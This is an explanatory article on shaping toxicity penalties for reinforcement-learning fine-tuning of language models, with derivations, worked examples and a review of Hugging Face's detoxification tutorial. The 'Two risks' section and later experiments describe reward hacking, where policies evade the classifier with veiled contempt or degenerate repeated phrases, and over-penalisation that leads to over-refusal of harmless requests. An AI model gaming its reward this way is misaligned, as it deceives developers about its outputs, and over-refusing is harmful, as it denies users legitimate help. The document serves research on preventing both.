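# Reward shaping functions for toxicity penalties in language model fine-tuning

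## Toxicity scores as a training reward

Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in text that comes largely from the web, and they pick up the abusive language in some of that text. Developers can reduce it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. One way to fine-tune is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. To discourage toxic text, developers add a toxicity classifier, a second model that scores how likely a text is to be abusive, hateful or insulting. A penalty function turns that score into an amount to subtract from the reward.

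Developers have to choose a function that converts the toxicity score into a penalty. The penalty can rise in proportion to the score, stay close to zero for mild text and climb steeply for the worst, level off at a ceiling, or jump at a threshold. Developers also have to decide how much weight the penalty gets relative to anything else in the reward, such as helpfulness. These choices affect which texts the model stops writing and what it writes instead.

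### One training step

The model being trained is usually called the policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its writing as a series of decisions, in which the policy uses the prompt and the text so far to pick the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward is normally zero until the last token, when the classifier scores the complete answer, so the algorithm has to divide the credit among the tokens.

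Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a tutorial from the company that hosts many open models, contains a simple version of the loop. It starts from a public dataset of sentence openings and keeps those with a toxicity score above 0.3, because provocative openings draw out more toxic text and so give the policy more to learn from. The policy continues an opening of 10 to 15 tokens with about 30 new ones. A classifier scores the result, and the algorithm updates the policy. In the tutorial the classifier supplies the whole reward. Where there is also a reward $r(x,y)$ for answering prompt $x$ well with answer $y$, the penalty comes off it:

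$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda P(c)$$

Here $c$ is the toxicity score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), $P$ is the penalty function and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. For example, an invented prompt might be "The referee blew his whistle and the fans called him". One sampled continuation is "a worthless idiot", which scores 0.8, and another is "over to complain", which scores 0.05. If both earn $r=1$ for fluent English, $\lambda$ is 2 and the penalty equals the score, the first gets a reward of −0.6 and the second gets 0.9. The update makes the second slightly more likely and the first slightly less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt.

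### What a toxicity classifier returns

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity.

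Hugging Face used a different classifier, a publicly available version of the RoBERTa language model. Its training data come from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Over four rounds, annotators wrote and labelled about 40,000 entries, many of them meant to trick that round's model, and 54% of the entries were hateful. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity, so such a model might well miss a plain insult to a referee.

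Newer classifiers are mostly guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *TRACE* (2026) lists guard models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels prompts and answers safe or unsafe across 14 hazard categories, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), so the user must define harm in the prompt. Many hazards do not involve abusive language, so a penalty from a guard model will often apply to harmful answers in general.

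*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) compares commercial moderation services, which also differ in the form of their output. Azure AI Content Safety returns a whole number from 0 to 7, LakeraGuard one of five levels, and OpenAI's service a continuous score between 0 and 1. Even a smooth penalty function can produce at most eight different penalties from Azure's scores.

Classifiers that return a probability first compute a raw number, the logit $z$, which has no upper or lower limit, and then squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1:

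$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. Moving from 0.5 to 0.59 changes the logit by less than 0.4, while the equally large step in probability from 0.9 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4. A reward made of logits therefore keeps moving where a reward made of probabilities has gone nearly flat. (The RoBERTa model has two raw outputs, one for each label, and the probability depends on the difference between them.)

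Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's score is a true probability of toxicity. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as one because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, that is, adjusted its scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call the scores uncalibrated because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. The two readings can be reconciled, since a score of 0.8 may well mean four toxic comments in five on that balanced dataset, but language models produce a very different mixture. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, found that about 4.2% of continuations by GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, scored above 0.5 when the prompt was harmless. If 4% of outputs really are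 toxic, and toxic and harmless texts otherwise look like those in Jigsaw's dataset, the 4-to-1 odds that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic fall to $4 \times 0.04/0.96$, or about 1 to 6. About six in seven outputs with that score would then be harmless but receive the same penalty as the toxic ones.

That calculation relies on a convenient assumption, but a small check by Gehman and colleagues also suggests caution with machine-written text. Their own judgements agreed with Perspective's on 88 of 100 sampled web documents and 80 of 100 GPT-2 texts.

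### The objective and the algorithms

A policy that had only to avoid penalties could settle on one bland sentence and repeat it for every prompt. To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

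where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the KL coefficient. The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are: the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was contributes $\ln 10$, about 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that costs 0.23 of reward. The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the total to one.

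Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one way to approach that maximum. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. PPO then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short. The difference between the reward and the prediction, called the advantage, determines the size of the change. PPO also clips each update, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion (commonly 20%) from its value at sampling time, moving it further in the same direction brings no more benefit. The critic has to predict rewards on the scale the penalty function produces, and rare, very large penalties are hard to predict.

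Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without a critic, like most current methods in Yang and colleagues' survey. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and grades each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If a linear toxicity penalty is the only reward, four answers with toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.75 get advantages of about 0.69, 0.52, 0.52 and −1.73. Doubling the penalty strength would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation would double too. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. If the scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1, although the difference between the answers may be only classifier noise.

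People who train language models tend to use "reward shaping" loosely, for any transformation of a raw score before it serves as reward, which includes toxicity penalties. In the term's older meaning, potential-based shaping, the designer gives every unfinished text $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and, at each token, adds the change in that value to the reward. Without discounting, these changes add up to the value of the finished text minus the value of the prompt. If all finished texts have value zero, every answer to a given prompt receives the same total bonus, so the best policy stays the same. A toxicity penalty is meant to change the best policy, so that guarantee does not apply to it.

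### Measuring the result

Much of the evidence on detoxification comes from a dataset that Gehman and colleagues built. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half, using the first half as a prompt and keeping the second as the original continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic by themselves, scoring at least 0.5.

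To test a model, researchers sample 25 continuations of each prompt and score them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts:

$$\mathrm{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{1\le i\le 25} c(y_{j,i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $y_{j,i}$ is the $i$-th continuation of prompt $j$. The other common measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or higher. For GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues reported an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts, compared with 0.75 and 88% on toxic ones.

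Those figures are compatible with the 4.2% that Surana and colleagues found, because a small risk on each draw adds up over 25 draws. For the same reason, results with different numbers of draws are not comparable. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, samples ten continuations per prompt, which alone lowers the expected maximum. It also reports the average of all scores.

The date of scoring also matters, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the original prompts in February 2023. The number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged. When they rescored stored outputs from HELM, a Stanford benchmark that then covered 37 models, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.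 For one detoxification method only a few months old, the expected maximum dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, a reduction large enough to pass for a respectable training result.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. The deadline for new access requests passed in February. Hartmann and colleagues, who counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to recheck results on those texts, but not to repeat a training run, because the policy writes new text at every step and the archive has no scores for it. Anyone who wants to rerun an experiment with Perspective as the reward will need a substitute classifier, and a different result could then be due to either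 the classifier or the penalty. Experiments with downloadable classifiers, such as the RoBERTa model, can be rerun with the same classifier as long as someone keeps the file.

### Two risks

Over-penalisation happens when a penalty suppresses harmless text along with toxic text. Suppose a user asks for help answering an uncle who called the neighbours parasites. A good reply might begin, "Calling them parasites is cruel, and it isn't true." The classifier gives this a toxicity score of 0.7 because it contains the insult, even though it objects to it. After enough such penalties, the policy stops repeating what the uncle said and offers a vague remark about respecting all opinions. Hartmann and colleagues list the labelling of replies to hate as hateful among Perspective's known failures, along with inflated scores for harmless sentences that mention minorities. In chat models, over-penalisation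 often takes the form of over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests.

Classifier exploitation is the reverse case: the policy earns a low toxicity score through the classifier's errors. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a policy might at first call a family of immigrants filthy and score 0.95, then later produce "One does notice that families like theirs have never quite learned how a decent household is run" and score 0.06. Training reinforces the second sentence, so the average score falls although the output is still contemptuous. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 where the same insult in English got 0.97, and read only the first 501 characters of any text. A policy can come to exploit such flaws without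 any planning, because the algorithm reinforces whatever happens to score well. Expected maximum toxicity will not reveal the problem if the same classifier supplies both the reward and the test. Detecting it requires human readers or a second classifier that makes different errors.

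## How the shape of a penalty changes what the model writes

A penalty function determines how much reward a model loses at each toxicity score, including the middling scores that classifiers give to a good deal of harmless text. How these penalties change the model in a real training run depends on many practical details. However, the training objective has a single best policy for any given reward, and a short calculation shows how much toxic and harmless text that policy still produces.

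### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and treat its possible answers as a long but finite list. For that prompt the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big]$$

and the probabilities have to add up to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for a constraint of this kind. It adds $\mu\big(\sum_y\pi(y|x)-1\big)$ to the objective, differentiates with respect to the probability of each answer and sets the result to zero:

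$$R(x,y)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+1\Big)+\mu=0$$

All answers share the same $\beta$ and the same $\mu$, so the logarithm must equal $R/\beta$ plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ rescales the total to one. The formula does not depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it both to human preferences and to answers that a program can check, and a toxicity classifier fits in just as well.

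$Z$ drops out when two answers to the same prompt are compared with each other. Suppose answer $y$ has toxicity score $c$, answer $y_0$ has no penalty, and both are equally good in every other respect. Then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y_0|x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0|x)}\;e^{-\lambda P(c)/\beta}$$

The penalty multiplies the answer's original odds by $e^{-\lambda P(c)/\beta}$. With $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0.2$ and a penalty of 1, the multiplier is $e^{-5}$, so the answer's odds relative to the unpenalised answer fall by a factor of about 148.

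Adding the same number to every answer's reward changes nothing, as *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) also notes, because the extra factor appears in $Z$ too and cancels out. The detoxification experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) gives a complete answer a reward of 1 minus its Perspective score, which in this calculation is the same as a linear penalty of strength 1.

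The shape of the penalty matters because of the KL term. Without that term, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy would write only the highest-reward answers. If toxicity were the only concern, those would be the same answers under any penalty that always rises with the toxicity score. With the KL term, the best policy keeps a mixture of answers, in proportions that depend on how far apart their penalties are.

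### Five penalty functions

All five functions below start from a penalty of 0 at $c=0$. Both exponential forms have a curvature $k$ greater than zero.

| Shape | Penalty $P(c)$ | Slope | Penalty at $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $c$ | $1$ | 1 |
| Step at 0.5 | 0 below 0.5, otherwise 1 | 0, with a jump at 0.5 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | $-\ln(1-c)$ | $\dfrac{1}{1-c}$ | no limit |
| Saturating exponential | $\dfrac{1-e^{-kc}}{1-e^{-k}}$ | $\dfrac{k\,e^{-kc}}{1-e^{-k}}$ | 1 |
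| Growing exponential | $\dfrac{e^{kc}-1}{e^{k}-1}$ | $\dfrac{k\,e^{kc}}{e^{k}-1}$ | 1 |

The two exponential forms are mirror images. With $k=5$, the slope of the saturating form falls from about 5.03 at a score of 0 to 0.03 at a score of 1, and the slope of the growing form rises from 0.03 to 5.03. Both approach the linear penalty as $k$ nears zero. When $k$ is very large, the saturating form applies almost the full penalty even at low scores, while the growing form applies almost none until the score is close to 1.

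Where the penalty is steep, a small difference in toxicity score can have a large effect on what the model writes. Two harmless sentences might score 0.01 and 0.05, a gap that could easily be classifier noise. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 5, the saturating form cuts the odds of the higher-scoring sentence relative to the other by 58%, the linear form by 18%, and the growing form by less than 1%.

The logarithmic penalty has a particularly simple interpretation. Its multiplier is $(1-c)^{\lambda/\beta}$, so when the penalty strength equals the KL coefficient the best policy is

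$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,(1-c)}{Z(x)}$$

If $c$ is the probability that the classifier labels the text toxic, then $1-c$ is the probability of the label "not toxic", and $Z$ is the overall probability that an answer from the reference model gets that label. By Bayes' rule, the best policy is then the reference model conditioned on the label "not toxic". Korbak and colleagues derive this result for a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, with $\beta=1$. A developer could get the same distribution without any training by drawing answers from the reference model and keeping each with probability $1-c$. If $\lambda$ is five times $\beta$, an answer must pass five independent checks, each with probability $1-c$.

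The reverse of this formula has served as a test problem for sampling methods. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) multiplied a model's probabilities by a classifier's probability of "toxic", so that the target distribution consisted mostly of toxic stories. The paper observed that this graded target gave a smoother learning signal than a threshold. A step penalty has the same drawback as the threshold, because it gives a policy no credit for lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.6.

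A growing exponential penalty on a toxicity score is bounded, because the score never exceeds 1. Its maximum is 1, the same as for the linear, step and saturating forms, and at the same strength none of them can reduce an answer's odds by more than a factor of $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. Only the logarithmic form is unbounded. If the input is a logit instead, the exponential is also unbounded, because $e^z$ equals $c/(1-c)$, which is 9 at a probability of 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. An S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the same logit would level off.

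The term "saturating" can mislead in a similar way. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends that rewards based on a general preference score be bounded, rising quickly at first and then leveling off. Such a reward levels off among the best answers, whereas a saturating toxicity penalty levels off among the most toxic ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "My new neighbour is". The reference model continues 80% of the time with something plain, such as "a retired teacher", which the toxicity classifier scores 0. Another 15% of the time it mentions that the neighbour is gay, which is harmless but scores 0.3. The remaining 5% of continuations are abuse, such as "a worthless parasite", and score 0.9. All three kinds of continuation are equally good English. The parameters are $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $k = 5$.

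Under the linear penalty, the harmless mentions keep $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, of their original weight, and the abuse keeps $e^{-4.5}$, or 1.1%. The weights are then 0.80, 0.0335 and 0.00056. Dividing each by their sum, 0.834, gives the policy's new shares, and the same steps give the shares for the other functions:

| Penalty | $P(0.3)$ | $P(0.9)$ | Plain | Harmless but suspected | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
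| None | 0 | 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.90 | 95.9% | 4.0% | 0.07% |
| Step at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0.04% |
| Logarithmic | 0.36 | 2.30 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.00006% |
| Saturating exponential | 0.78 | 0.996 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Growing exponential | 0.02 | 0.60 | 85.5% | 14.2% | 0.26% |

The step and saturating penalties leave almost the same amount of abuse, but the model gives harmless answers that mention gay neighbours about 40 times as often under the step penalty as under the saturating one. Even the ordinary linear penalty removes nearly three quarters of these answers. The growing exponential penalty keeps most of them but leaves about four times as much abuse as the linear penalty.

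### Changing the strength

A developer who found 0.26% abuse too high could raise $\lambda$. Under the growing exponential, doubling $\lambda$ to 2 reduces abuse to 0.013%, less than under the linear penalty at $\lambda=1$, and harmless mentions still make up 12.9% of answers. Doubling $\lambda$ under the linear penalty reduces abuse to 0.0008%, but it also cuts harmless mentions from 4.0% to 0.9%.

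Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would have the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, because the multiplier contains only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Korbak and colleagues similarly note that $\beta$ can be absorbed into the scale of the reward. But when answers also differ in helpfulness, lowering $\beta$ strengthens the pull towards helpful answers as well as the penalty, because the helpfulness reward is also divided by $\beta$.

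Comparing shapes at equal $\lambda$ therefore mixes the effect of shape with the effect of strength. It is fairer to adjust $\lambda$ for each function until it reduces the odds of abuse, relative to plain answers, by the same amount as the linear penalty did. The odds of the harmless mentions then depend only on the ratio $P(0.3)/P(0.9)$, which is the penalty for a harmless mention divided by the penalty for abuse.

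| Penalty | Strength $\lambda$ | $P(0.3)/P(0.9)$ | Harmless but suspected | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 15.8% | 0.06% |
| Growing exponential | 1.49 | 0.04 | 13.6% | 0.06% |
| Logarithmic | 0.39 | 0.15 | 8.5% | 0.06% |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.33 | 4.0% | 0.07% |
| Saturating exponential | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.5% | 0.07% |

Once the strengths match in this way, the shape of the penalty determines how the policy treats borderline text. When both penalties had a strength of 1, the logarithmic one looked slightly harsher on harmless mentions than the linear one. When both leave the same amount of abuse, the logarithmic penalty leaves more than twice as many harmless mentions as the linear one.

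The step and the growing exponential are still not always the right choice, because real abuse can also get middling scores. At these strengths, an insult that scores 0.5 keeps 57% of its original odds under the growing exponential and 8% under the linear penalty. A step at 0.5 catches that insult but leaves one that scores 0.49 untouched. A light penalty on middling scores suits a classifier that gives them mostly to harmless text, and a heavier one suits a classifier that often gives them to veiled contempt. Developers can find out which kind of classifier they have by asking people to read a sample of the policy's borderline outputs.

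No penalty shape can separate texts with identical toxicity scores. If a polite sneer at immigrants and a harmless remark about them both score 0.06, every penalty function multiplies the odds of the model writing each one by the same factor.

### Why training stops short

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the exponential formula as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective. No developer can list and reweight every possible answer, so PPO approximates the result through many small updates based on samples. GRPO's rescaling of rewards can cancel $\lambda$.

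Korbak and colleagues note that the ideal mixture can also lie outside the set of distributions that a model with a fixed architecture can represent. The same weights produce both insults and the harmless sentences that resemble them, so an update against one kind of text can affect the other. They also concede that the theory does not yet explain why other researchers saw average reward rise roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

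Another difficulty is that the objective offers little incentive to remove the last of the abuse. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, write out an identity for the average return, meaning the reward minus the KL charge. In the notation used here it is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

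so a policy's shortfall from the maximum is exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from the best policy. In the neighbour example with the linear penalty at $\lambda=1$ and no other reward, the reference model has a return of −0.090 and the best policy −0.036. A policy that still wrote 0.5% abuse, with its other answers in the ideal proportions, would have a return only about 0.001 below the maximum. It would write over seven times as much abuse as the best policy and still have collected 98% of the available improvement.

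Training also runs out of abusive answers to learn from. An algorithm such as PPO directly lowers the probability of an abusive answer only when the policy writes it. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, for example because the policy has learned to avoid something similar. At the logarithmic optimum in the example, abuse appears about once in 1.65 million answers. With 500 answers per update, training would encounter it about once in 3,300 updates, so it is unlikely to reach the very low figure in the table.

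Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this slowdown in a small experiment. They trained DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its outputs to two tokens. They could then calculate the exact probability that an output contained a word from a list of mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples. The reward was a toxicity classifier's logit for "not toxic". PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, reduced the probability of these words quickly at first, then made little further progress. The researchers' own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward outputs and then makes the first model less likely to write them. It reached a much lower probability of the listed words with nearly the same average reward.

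Training methods with the same optimum can also produce different policies when the reward measures general preferences rather than toxicity. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two training schedules. One periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. The other keeps the original reference model and lowers the KL coefficient to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on. If every stage converged, both would produce the same policy, since multiplying by $e^{R/\beta}$ three times is the same as multiplying by $e^{3R/\beta}$ once. In the experiment, lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as replacing the reference model.

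The formula also implies that reward and divergence from the reference model should rise together as $\beta$ falls. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied $\beta$ across training runs and found that final rewards did not rise steadily with divergence, which it attributed to considerable statistical noise. Such noise could easily hide a modest difference between two penalty functions unless experimenters repeated each run several times.

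### Experiments with other shapes

Zhao and colleagues also provide the closest published test of an exponential toxicity penalty. As a baseline for their own method, they replaced the classifier's logit $r$ with

$$r'=r-a\,e^{-br}$$

where $a$ sets the strength of the extra penalty and $b$ its curvature. With $a=b=1$, an output with a logit of 4 loses about 0.02 and one with a logit of −4 loses about 55. This is the unbounded kind of exponential, because its input is a logit. In a version of the two-token experiment with a heavy KL charge, RePULSe made swearing less likely than this penalty did, for a similar average return. Even a steep penalty acts only on outputs that the policy samples.

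Policies trained without a KL penalty typically ended up writing "member member" or "contributor contributor", which the researchers attribute to a quirk of the classifier. Adding the penalty led them to write phrases such as "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

The same work compares the exponential with another shape only in a preliminary test on a general preference reward. In that test, a step penalty performed about as well as the exponential on a model with 135 million parameters. The researchers counted outputs with a reward below −5 as bad, and they got fewer of these by placing the step at −3 than at −5 (the appendix prints both thresholds without the minus sign). They suspect that penalising moderately bad text also taught the model to avoid the worst. The optimum formula doesn't account for such spillover, because it adjusts each answer by its own reward alone.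 Spillover would be a reason to use penalties that start early.

Nobody appears to have published a head-to-head test of the linear, step, logarithmic, saturating and growing forms on a toxicity classifier's scores. The nearest substitute with a different reward comes from Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, who worked with a harmlessness score that covers harmful answers in general. They borrowed their shape from economics, where a curve that is steep at the bottom and flat at the top describes aversion to risk. For a harmlessness reward $h$, the version that worked best was

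$$f(h)=\begin{cases}2h & \text{if } h\le 0\\ \ln(h+1) & \text{if } h>0\end{cases}$$

When harmlessness is below zero, each further loss lowers the reward twice as much as before. Above zero, further improvements raise the reward less and less. As a penalty, this function resembles the growing exponential because it increases slowly for acceptable answers and faster for bad ones, but it becomes a straight line below zero.

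The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of $f(h)$ and an unaltered helpfulness reward, and compared it with the same model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A larger Gemma model judged the answers. Excluding ties, the model trained with $f(h)$ won 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. Its harmlessness win rate was 61% when each tie counted as half a win. The plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, so part of the gain may come from a stronger penalty on harmful answers rather than from the penalty's shape.

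They then removed one part of the function at a time. Without the logarithm, harmlessness dropped slightly and helpfulness improved slightly. Without the doubled slope, the model became markedly evasive and much less helpful. This is odd because the remaining function is nowhere steeper than the plain sum. It shrinks the gaps in harmlessness between answers or leaves them the same, so at the optimum the model should have been less evasive than the baseline. The evasiveness must therefore have come from the training process or from chance.

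## Logits, logarithms and probabilities in Hugging Face's detoxification experiment

Hugging Face wrote its detoxification tutorial to demonstrate TRL, its open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. The tutorial includes a small comparison of three ways to turn a single toxicity classifier's output into a reward. The team chose the raw logit.

The experiment used three models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-Neo with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The team picked the smallest because it was the most toxic of four small models they compared, although its continuations of a subset of RealToxicityPrompts averaged a toxicity score of only 0.02. They trained each model with PPO on sentence openings with a toxicity score above 0.3. Training converged equally well with openings of 5 to 8 tokens and 15 to 20 tokens, but the longer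 ones led to more toxic text, so the team compromised on 10 to 15.

### Three rewards from one classifier

The toxicity score is $c=1/(1+e^{g})$, where $g$ is the RoBERTa classifier's logit for "neutral" minus its logit for "toxic". The team tried the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score and the raw neutral logit as the reward, and found that training converged much more smoothly with the raw logit. They reported this in a single sentence, without curves, numbers or a count of runs, so it is best read as practical advice.

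The slopes of the three forms suggest a reason. PPO receives one number per continuation and does not differentiate the classifier. The slope determines how far apart the rewards for two texts are when the classifier is somewhat more confident about one than the other. The table gives the slope of each reward with respect to $g$. It has two logarithmic rows because "the log of the toxicity score" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it needs a minus sign to serve as a reward, but the team may have meant the logarithm of the neutral probability, which corresponds to the logarithmic penalty $-\ln(1-c)$.

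| Reward | Slope | At $c=0.001$ | At $c=0.5$ | At $c=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "neutral", $1-c$ | $c(1-c)$ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| $-\ln c$ | $1-c$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| $\ln(1-c)$ | $c$ | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Raw neutral logit, roughly $g/2$ | about ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ½ in the last row assumes that the two logits mirror each other, so that one falls by about as much as the other rises. They roughly do in some outputs that Sabaina Haroon, in *Difficulty understanding Roberta reward model behavior*, posted on the forum of the course provider DeepLearning.AI:

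| Text | Neutral logit | Toxic logit | Probability of "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not hate you" | 4.62 | −4.20 | 0.99985 |
| "I hate you" | 4.71 | −4.15 | 0.99986 |
| "I hate you and want to kill you Roberta." | 4.31 | −3.66 | 0.99965 |

The reward for the death threat is 0.31 lower than for "I do not hate you" when the raw logit is used, but only 0.0002 lower when the probability is used. The smaller difference would be undetectable among the other sources of variation in training.

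Most continuations by these models are harmless, so most comparisons between samples fall in this flat region. The probability reward is almost the same for nearly the whole batch and drops by close to 1 for an occasional toxic continuation. The number of toxic continuations in a batch depends partly on chance, which makes the updates uneven. The raw logit differs for every continuation, so the policy can learn from each batch.

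This explanation works less well for the logarithm. If the team used $\ln(1-c)$, the reward was as flat as the probability on harmless text, which is consistent with the poor convergence. If they used $-\ln c$, the reward was even steeper than the raw logit on harmless text and flat only on text the classifier was sure was toxic, so the slopes would give a much weaker reason to prefer the logit.

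Some of the logit reward's advantage may have come from its larger scale rather than its shape. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, whereas the neutral logit is above 4 for Haroon's sentences and would be near −4 for a text that the classifier was equally sure was toxic. At the same KL coefficient, the difference in reward between clearly toxic and clearly harmless text is therefore about eight or nine times as large with logits. The tutorial does not mention any adjustment for this.

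### Rewards for text that is already harmless

The raw logit keeps rising after a text has become harmless. Suppose two harmless continuations are equally likely under the reference model and have toxicity probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001. With $\beta=0.5$ and the logit taken as $g/2$, the best policy generates the second ten times as often as the first. With the probability as reward, it generates the second less than 0.2% more often. A reward curve that rises smoothly during training may therefore partly reflect the policy finding text that the classifier classifies as harmless with more confidence, long after the abusive text has disappeared.

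This matters more because the classifier does not rank such texts reliably. In Haroon's examples, "I hate you" gets a slightly higher reward than "I do not hate you". "I hate you" also has a slightly higher toxic logit, but the reward does not use the toxic logit. Another forum user added vulgar language to a test sentence, and the classifier still gave it a neutral probability above 99%.

Part of the reason may be that the classifier focuses on hate speech, and a threat against Roberta does not obviously target a group. But the classifier can still give a personal insult a high score, such as 0.86 for "he is a douchebag" in Hugging Face's example code for its toxicity metric. A policy trained on the raw logit would learn to avoid that insult, and would also learn from the small and sometimes backwards differences among sentences that score near zero.

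The choice between probability and logit can matter less under GRPO, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If Haroon's three sentences formed a group, their probabilities would give advantages of 0.67, 0.74 and −1.41, and their neutral logits would give 0.44, 0.95 and −1.38. Both would discourage the threat about equally, even though the three probabilities differ only in the fourth decimal place.

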